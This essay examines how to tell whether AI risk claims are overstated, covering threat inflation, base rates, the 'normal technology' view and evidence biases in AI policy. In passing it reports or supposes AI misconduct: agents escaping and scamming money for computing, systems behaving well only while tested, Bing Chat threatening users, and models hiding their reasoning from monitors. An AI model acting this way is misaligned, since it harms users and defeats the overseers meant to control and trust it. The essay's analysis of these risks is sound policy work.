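# Fear and evidence in AI policy: how to tell whether a risk is overstated

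## Background: risk narratives, fear and evidence in AI policy

Many proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) aim to prevent harms that have not yet happened. People who propose them usually offer a risk narrative, which is an account of how a technology leads to harm, given as a reason to act. Critics often answer that the narrative is overstated, meaning that it presents the harm as more likely, more severe or closer in time than its evidence supports. Both sides appeal to evidence, but they disagree about how much a policy needs and what counts as evidence.

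On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their systems more slowly. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with him, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Warnings from inside the companies had been building for a week. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote in support that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

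Other commentators called the same warnings a panic. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, described the extinction claim as "completely unsubstantiated". Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. The industry was also divided over a coordinated slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed one. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, the episode was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

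Few of these critics thought AI harmless. Bode expects people to use AI agents maliciously, perhaps to attack a power grid, and he accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. Albergotti (2026) objected in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blind belief in extinction warnings leads people to miss real risks such as economic destabilization. Asking whether AI is dangerous therefore does not distinguish the two camps very well, and it helps to examine each part of a risk narrative separately.

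### The five parts of a risk narrative

A risk narrative makes up to five claims, and a speaker can exaggerate any of them while getting the others right.

- Likelihood: how probable the harm is. Hubinger's 10% and Bode's flat denial both concern this.
- Severity: how bad the harm would be. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, can imagine AI agents that one day escape and scam money to pay for their own computing. He doubts that they could wipe out the banking system's records, because most large institutions hold backups cut off from any network.
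- Nearness: how soon it could come. Hubinger spoke of a decade, and Amodei's essay gave one of its scenarios six to twelve months.
- The share due to AI. The usual term is marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Bode touches on it when he remarks that bad actors have put every generation of technology to bad use.
- The power of the proposed policy to help. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America cannot pause because China will not. If he is right, an American pause could fail even against a real danger.

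Four of these combine roughly by multiplication, so small exaggerations compound. Suppose a hypothetical harm would cost $100 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, half of that risk comes from AI, and a proposed rule would remove half of AI's share. The rule's expected savings are then 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $2.5 billion. If each of the four numbers is twice its true value, the true savings are only about $156 million, a sixteenth of that figure. A critic who understates every number makes the same mistake in the other direction. Nearness instead determines how much time there is to get better numbers.

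Threat inflation, a related term, means presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. People who inflate a threat are not necessarily lying, since they may believe what they say.

### Justifying a policy by fear or by evidence

A fear-based justification defends a policy by emphasizing how frightening an outcome is, with little about how likely it is or whether the policy would prevent it. An evidence-based justification cites findings on how likely and how large a harm is, and on the policy's effect. The two differ in the support they give for a claim, which is hard to judge from tone, as two invented cases show.

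Suppose a health regulator announces that a hospital's dosing software will kill patients unless a pharmacist approves every order. This alarming warning is based on a trial of 20,000 orders, in which the software recommended ten times the correct dose on 40 occasions and pharmacists caught 38 of them. The regulator can state how often the error occurs, how serious it is and how much the rule would help. Now suppose an education ministry tells schools that a tutoring program poses minimal risk and needs no review. The ministry has no evidence for this calm statement, because nobody has tested the program with children or collected complaints about it.

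Stating a risk as a number also does not show what kind of justification supports it. Hubinger presented his 10% as a personal view. It has some value as a report of what a well-placed specialist believes, but neither his estimate nor Bode's certainty that nothing of the sort is happening is a measurement.

Much of the evidence about AI comes from demonstrations, which are tests or staged scenarios in which a system shows a harmful ability or behaviour. A demonstration establishes that something can happen, but not the system's propensity, which is how often it does the thing in ordinary use. Predicting what will happen outside the test requires extrapolation, an inference from what someone saw in one setting to what will happen in another setting, at another scale or at a later date. Claims of safety need extrapolation just as much, since a system that behaved well in the laboratory may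 meet conditions that testers never tried.

### Base rates, likelihood ratios and missing evidence

Two ideas from statistics help in judging evidence. The base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, or events of a given kind have happened. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

A medical test shows how the base rate and the likelihood ratio work together. Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease, so the base rate is 1%. The test comes back positive for 9 of the 10 people who are ill and for 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A positive result is therefore nine times as probable in an ill person (90%) as in a healthy one (10%), so the likelihood ratio is 9. This is strong evidence, but only 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or one in twelve. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives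 the same answer, odds of 1 to 11. If 200 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would give 180 true positives and 80 false ones, and a person who tested positive would have a 69% chance of being ill.

When the head of an AI company publicly warns of a danger, a listener can ask the same two questions. The first is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Sacks suspected that the companies might be issuing such warnings to win favourable rules. If they would have issued them whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the warnings should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The same test applies to reassurance from Huang, whose company sells AI chips, and from Zuckerberg, whose company builds AI models. The second question, about the base rate, is harder to answer. A clinic can count past patients, but people estimating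 the risk of a harm that has never occurred must choose what to compare it with, and they choose different comparisons.

The test also helps explain the difference between "no evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm", which policy debates often blur. The first may mean only that nobody looked, while the second requires a search that would probably have found the harm if it were there. In the group of 1,000, 892 people test negative and just 1 of them is ill, so a negative result cuts a person's chance of disease from 1% to about 0.1%. If a poor test detected only 2 of the 10 ill people, with as many false positives as before, a negative result would leave the chance at 0.9%, close to the 1% for someone who never took a test.

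The problem is worse for extinction, because anyone alive to check will find that it has not happened. Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, joked that people who shrug off doomsday predictions will "be wrong exactly once". He does not take talk of extinction within five to ten years seriously, but he argues that a harm far short of extinction can still be terrible, and that "so far so good" is no argument against the risk of such harm.

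Judgements of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm means acting against a harm that was not coming, like treating one of the 99 healthy people with a positive result. A missed danger means failing to act against a harm that was coming, like sending home the one ill person with a negative result. The precautionary principle is a family of rules saying that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to put off protection. Following it tends to mean accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. People who follow it then face the prevention problem, which is that false alarms and averted dangers both end without harm and so are hard to tell apart afterwards. If a doctor treats all 108 people with positive results and they all stay well, the doctor cannot tell from their later health which 9 needed the treatment.

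### From the 2023 statement to the polls of 2026

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or policy. According to techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*, the signatories included Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI; the third, Yann LeCun, had not signed. An open letter earlier that year had asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Some experts thought the letter overstated the risk, while others accepted the risk but opposed the pause.

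The phrase "evidence-based" became a slogan in 2024, during the fight over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop or that took very large computing resources to train, according to Legal Dive, and it required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of those safeguards as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for applying strict standards to large systems regardless of how they were used. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that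 he had recruited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help produce a "science-based" analysis of where the most advanced models were heading. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main sponsor, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped to craft the bill, and he rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time, many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. It took the subtext to be that policymakers should not address catastrophic risks until there was evidence of them. It granted that no AI system had yet helped an amateur to design a bioweapon, but argued that ideally such evidence would never appear. The slogan could thus mean either that findings should support a rule or that the harm should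 occur before the rule is made. Newsom did not hold the stricter view. In the same veto message, he called for "proactive guardrails" and said that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

By autumn 2026 worry about AI was widespread in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That question is easy to agree with, since a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned". Asked which worried them more,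 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A large majority, 86%, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed.

These figures measure how people feel, which affects what a legislature will pass, but they are weak evidence about the hazard. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. AI development was the same for both groups over those three years, so something besides the technical record must have influenced at least one of them.

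### Three positions on how much evidence a policy needs

One position holds that the gravest AI dangers are overstated and that lawmakers should rely mainly on existing law until there is firmer evidence of harm. Another holds that waiting for proof of an irreversible harm means acting too late, so serious warning signs are enough to justify protection. A third holds that each measure should match the evidence behind it. Under this approach, less burdensome steps such as testing and reporting would start now, while heavier restrictions would be tied to a trigger, which is a finding named in advance that makes a stated measure take effect or lapse.

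## The case that AI dangers are overstated

People who call AI dangers overstated usually have one of two worries. Some, mostly free-market writers and think tanks, fear that governments will adopt costly rules against harms that would never have happened, and they want lawmakers to do less. Others, mostly critics of the technology industry, fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, and they object to things like data centres and the use of AI in war. An argument that answers one worry may not answer the other.

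### Threat inflation and the Iraq debate

The idea of threat inflation comes from the study of foreign policy. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examined the 2002–03 American debate about invading Iraq. The Bush administration told the public that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, was cooperating with al-Qaeda, was close to acquiring nuclear weapons and already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of these claims held up, and Kaufmann found that the information needed to refute nearly all of them was available before the war.

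Every judgement of a threat involves some uncertainty, so Kaufmann gave four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. Any one of them is enough to show inflation, and he found all four in the Iraq case.

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on many factual questions that have little to do with one another. A disinterested analyst would be unlikely to reach such a uniform result.
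- The speaker demands less proof of alarming evidence than of reassuring evidence.
- The reasoning is circular. Officials cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The expert test is the hardest to apply to AI, because many of the people who know most about the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them. The other three tests require only a close reading of the argument. A scenario in which AI gains dangerous abilities, hides them, escapes and then defeats every defence assumes the worst at each step, and its author should have to support each step separately. Readers can also apply the same tests to reassurance, by asking whether a writer assumes the best on every question or accepts comforting evidence without scrutiny.

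Kaufmann also gave reasons why the threat inflation succeeded. Officials shifted the debate from containing a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on the United States. They controlled the intelligence agencies' findings and published the ones that suited them, and the authority of the presidency made them more credible than their critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to restrain them, and the September 11 attacks had created an atmosphere of crisis. AI companies have a similar information advantage because they can study their unreleased systems and outsiders mostly cannot. They could use this advantage to exaggerate a danger or to play one down.

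The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes threat inflation to interest groups that benefit from it. It uses the same account to explain why fears outlast the dangers that caused them and why reactions to new threats are often slow. If this is right, people may worry too much about old dangers and too little about new ones, such as AI.

### Technopanics and the cost of needless rules

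Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applied the idea to technology policy. He used "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. He thought such panics reinforce themselves. Researchers find it easier to win grants for studying a problem than for showing there is none, journalists report the most negative results, and politicians want to be seen to act. Each group repeats what the others say until the claim is widely accepted.

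Thierer proposed countering appeals to fear by examining their reasoning. His example was the argument that violent video games make children violent, so children should not play them. He raised four objections: researchers dispute the link, other influences such as family life may explain the violence, children differ in how they react, and parents can manage the risk without a ban. The last objection applies even if the danger is real, because a rule can still be more burdensome than a milder measure that works nearly as well.

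To show the harm a needless rule could do, he described the 2004 launch of Gmail, Google's email service. Some privacy advocates campaigned to stop Google from matching advertisements to the words in people's messages. Lawmakers did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail. This is good evidence that a ban would have deprived many people of something they wanted, but weaker evidence that the privacy worry was mistaken, since people may accept a real loss of privacy in return for free email.

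*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applied the label "technopanic" to AI and documented extreme rhetoric from 2023 and early 2024. But rhetoric is a poor guide to the size of a hazard. Journalists and politicians would react in much the same way to a real danger, so a panic is weak evidence that a danger is overstated (its likelihood ratio is not far from 1). Thierer's four objections are a better test of a claim than his label.

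In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden argued against a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison. Hyden argued that the bill would end AI development in the United States while China carried on, and that this would hurt the economy and hold back new medicines and military technology. These would be serious losses, and the bill's supporters need to show that it would prevent enough harm to justify them.

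His alternative, that companies should regulate themselves, is less convincing. Hyden himself remarked that the AI executives' agreement on safety was only symbolic and that acting together would be harder. He suggested that this might be why some of them wanted regulation. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and self-regulation does not solve that problem.

### Reassurances that AI has overtaken

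Some arguments that the danger is overstated relied on what AI could not do, and several of these no longer hold. In *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied to that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He thought its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was misleading and climate change was a closer match, because fossil fuels are also useful and their risks also build up gradually. He then listed twelve fears about AI, from job losses and deepfakes to systems that seize control, and argued that they look more manageable when considered one at a time.

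Dividing the fears was useful, because testing students offline can deal with AI-written essays but would do nothing about autonomous weapons. But Moschella expected things to go tolerably well on nearly all twelve questions, even though many of them have little to do with one another. This resembles Kaufmann's worst-case pattern in reverse. One of Moschella's answers was that general machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. A result in mathematics does not show that AI surpasses people at everything, but it makes "a very long time" a poor basis for policy.

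Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) was more cautious. It accepted that developers would eventually have to face the risk of extinction, but advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms in the meantime. It argued that there was "plenty of time" because training ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns, and because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

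Both reasons are now out of date. AI kept improving quickly, whatever the returns from larger training runs, and it now does a good deal of AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI with human researchers more directly, by testing how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The argument for dealing with present harms may still hold, but it can no longer depend on the other problem being remote.

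### AI as a normal technology

A stronger version of the case accepts that AI may keep improving. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed societies greatly but gradually, and under human control. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean harmless or predictable. They noted that most observers had failed to foresee some harmful effects of chatbot companions, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not materialize.

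The argument that AI dangers are overstated begins with the slow pace of adoption. A laboratory may improve its methods suddenly, but other people then have to build products from them, and organizations have to change how they work. Electric generators brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let an unreliable car learn by crashing. Test scores provide little information about this process. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam measures knowledge of the law much better than it measures the ability to do a lawyer's daily work.

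One objection is that people have adopted AI very fast. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that computers were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the figures count users regardless of how many hours they spend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds the objection that more capable systems might help organizations adopt them, which electric generators could not do. It also finds the present evidence ambiguous, because the lack of a clear effect on the whole economy could mean that adoption is slow or that the gains will follow an initial period of investment.

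Adoption also matters less for some dangers than for others. It limits how fast AI can replace workers, because companies have to reorganize first, but a criminal can use AI in an attack without that step. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges this, and says that its answer to misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

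#### Ability and power

Many people fear that AI will become so capable that nobody can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor break this fear into two steps. Greater capability gives a system more power to change its surroundings, and more power leads to loss of control. Writers who worry about superintelligence often assume that the first step is unavoidable and try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

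They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI as a tool, except in a few tasks such as chess. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, they reason that world events are partly random and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

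By late 2026 there was some evidence against the forecasting prediction, but it had not clearly failed. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. A tie would be expected if both sides had reached the limit of predictability, but it would also occur briefly if AI was overtaking people, so the next few rounds will help show which is happening.

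Another difficulty with the argument about power is that people must choose to withhold power from AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do so because unreliable systems are bad for business, and because people will not trust a system with important tasks until it has worked well on minor ones. Their favourite example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than its more aggressive rivals, Cruise and Uber. They concede that the market did not reward caution in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

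A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people to detect it. The UK AI Security Institute later reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace inspecting that reasoning. This weakens the assumption that detection will keep up, though it does not show that models are deceiving their users in ordinary work.

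#### Specific defences and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think each danger needs its own defence, usually at the point where the harm would occur. An AI model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise protect against biological attacks by screening orders for dangerous materials, which also works against attackers who don't use AI.

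"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. This means that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled out an impact. On this view, governments should fund research into whether the assumptions behind the danger are true, rather than base restrictions on estimates such as Hubinger's 10%, which have neither a base rate nor a precise model behind them. But a speculative risk can still be serious, and astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may have to decide before the research is complete.

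They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Some measures, such as early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help under any view of AI. Others, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend these cautiously. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. They argue that knowledge of how to build it is already widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few models, a single leak or flaw can do great damage.

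The main reply, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is that AI may lead to weapons that are cheap to use and impractical to defend against, and that attackers may have an early lead even where defenders would eventually win. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They note that early computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. Their case against drastic restrictions therefore depends on governments doing a great deal of other work, and it doesn't support a government that neither restricts AI nor does that work.

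### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

The other group of critics is more concerned with who benefits from talk of AI's dangers than with the cost of rules. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing of the September warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI from classrooms were growing across party lines.

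In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball argued that the dispute should not be about probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose creations only they can understand, and that interviewers then accept their estimates without asking where they come from. His criticism of the coverage is fair, but his claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, since he also mentions warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Even if the industry did impose the story, that would not settle whether it is true.

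The charge that talk of AI doom distracts from present harms is older than the 2026 warnings. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the charge into causal steps and questions each. In one version, talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not mean anyone neglected bias or job losses as a result.

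Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly from the United States and some from the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes.

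The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the February experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the May experiment, where the items lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, that result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051). The effect did not reappear in the larger June experiment, in which every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

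These results count against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws the broader conclusion in its title. Lennard's own example fits too, since campaigns against data centres gained support while warnings of extinction filled the news. But reading five short items once is very different from seeing years of news coverage, and legislatures have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To test that, researchers would have to compare how committees and funders divided their time and money before and after such warnings became prominent.

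Concerns about AI's present harms and about future catastrophe may also overlap more than the charge of distraction implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political damage from existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. If so, some work on present harms would also reduce the risk of a later disaster, although a regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide which harms to investigate first.

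## The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that asking for firmer evidence before lawmakers act is itself a biased policy, though people who ask for it often treat the request as neutral. Some harms are far easier to study than others, and companies control much of what outsiders can examine, so a government that acts only on well-documented harms will keep overlooking the rest. Casper and colleagues want policy to use evidence, but they object to a standard so high that it also blocks the rules that would produce evidence. They were responding to people including Newsom, in his veto message; the investor Martin Casado, who wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk; and Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted strong evidence before any policy that is hard to reverse.

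### The tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents

Casper and colleagues note that companies facing regulation have often called for more research as a way to delay it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, describes two such cases, one of them tobacco. In 1954, an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That same year, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. After the companies lobbied against anything stronger, the first regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet. In 1998, the four largest firms settled with 52 states and territories for at least $200 billion over 25 years.

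The oil industry also knew more than it told the public. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. It gave 25% as a realistic estimate of the gas's increase by 2000. Researchers at what is now ExxonMobil later forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

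Casper and colleagues printed three unlabelled quotations side by side to show how familiar the argument sounds. They came from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress in 1965 against action on tobacco, the physicist Fred Singer arguing in 1990 against action on the climate, and members of Congress writing to Newsom in 2024 against SB 1047. All three said that the evidence was too weak. The resemblance is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it provides little evidence about the risks of AI. A company with a safe product would also object to costly rules, so the objection is about as likely whether or not the product is dangerous. The warnings also proved right in both historical cases, and a fair count would include warnings that proved wrong.

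AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that several of their leaders constantly talk about the dangers of AI. Hiscott (2025) accepts in *Smokescreen* that this limits the comparison. She adds the cynical explanation that executives who stress the difficulty of the problem make themselves look like the only people able to solve it.

A more serious weakness of the tobacco parallel is that smoking had already killed measurable numbers of people. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and a government that waited was ignoring documented deaths. Some AI harms are similar. The *California Report* lists scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent among the risks with clear evidence of harm. It lists AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, among the risks whose evidence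 is growing but unclear. There are no cases of either kind of catastrophe to count. The tobacco history therefore gives only weak support for acting on loss of control, though it strongly supports acting on scams.

The closing pages of Casper and colleagues' paper suggest how they would answer this objection, though they do not discuss it directly. They quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that early research on global warming and the ozone hole "involved predicting damage before it was detected". The predictions led people to look for the damage. On this view, a plausible harm is worth searching for even when there are no cases yet, and a government can require the search long before it has grounds for a ban.

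Climate change is a better precedent than tobacco for this reason, though still an imperfect one. Climate scientists had a physical mechanism, and anyone with the right instruments could measure carbon dioxide each year. The *California Report* says that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, which is true because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. No theory of how advanced AI will behave is nearly as well tested, so predictions about it deserve less confidence, even if they justify just as much checking.

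### Biases in the evidence about AI

If governments are to search for harms, it matters how good the current search is. Casper and colleagues describe six biases in it, the first being that companies choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Bing Chat could not directly harm them, and Microsoft fixed the problem. But the company did not publish an account of the technical and organizational choices that led to it, so other developers could not learn from it.

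Researchers also study what they can measure. They can fairly easily notice when a chatbot insults a demographic group and train it to stop. Chatbots trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people, and these biases are much harder to test for. Standard tests, known as benchmarks, can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could improve its score on such a test without making its model safer.

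A third bias gives more weight to harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, which helped persuade engineers to disregard safety warnings, and it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine flights were poor evidence of safety. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of destruction on every flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387), so the clean record was less than three times as probable for a perfectly safe craft as for a very dangerous one.

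Two of the biases come from the researchers. Most work in a handful of countries, and Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender. India has 22 official languages, a caste system and more religious conflict, so tests designed elsewhere can easily miss the prejudices that matter there. Researchers also tend to benefit from new technology. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that they overwhelmingly emphasized performance, with little about users' rights or ethics. According to Hiscott, only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible negative effect.

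The last source of bias is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Few of these faculty could claim to be entirely independent, though the figures include anyone who ever received an award and don't show that the research is wrong.

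Of these biases, secrecy and industry money probably lead people to underestimate the danger, but alarming experiments also attract more attention than dull ones, which can lead people to overestimate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that its own sample of studies probably contains too many striking results for this reason. The flaws in the evidence are a reason to collect better evidence, and nobody can assume that it will show a greater danger.

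### Fifteen rules for producing evidence

Casper and colleagues would collect this evidence through what they call process regulation, which governs how developers work. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Scientific ignorance can be a fair reason to delay a ban, which may be costly and pointless, but it is a poor reason to delay a labelling rule, which is cheap and reduces that ignorance.

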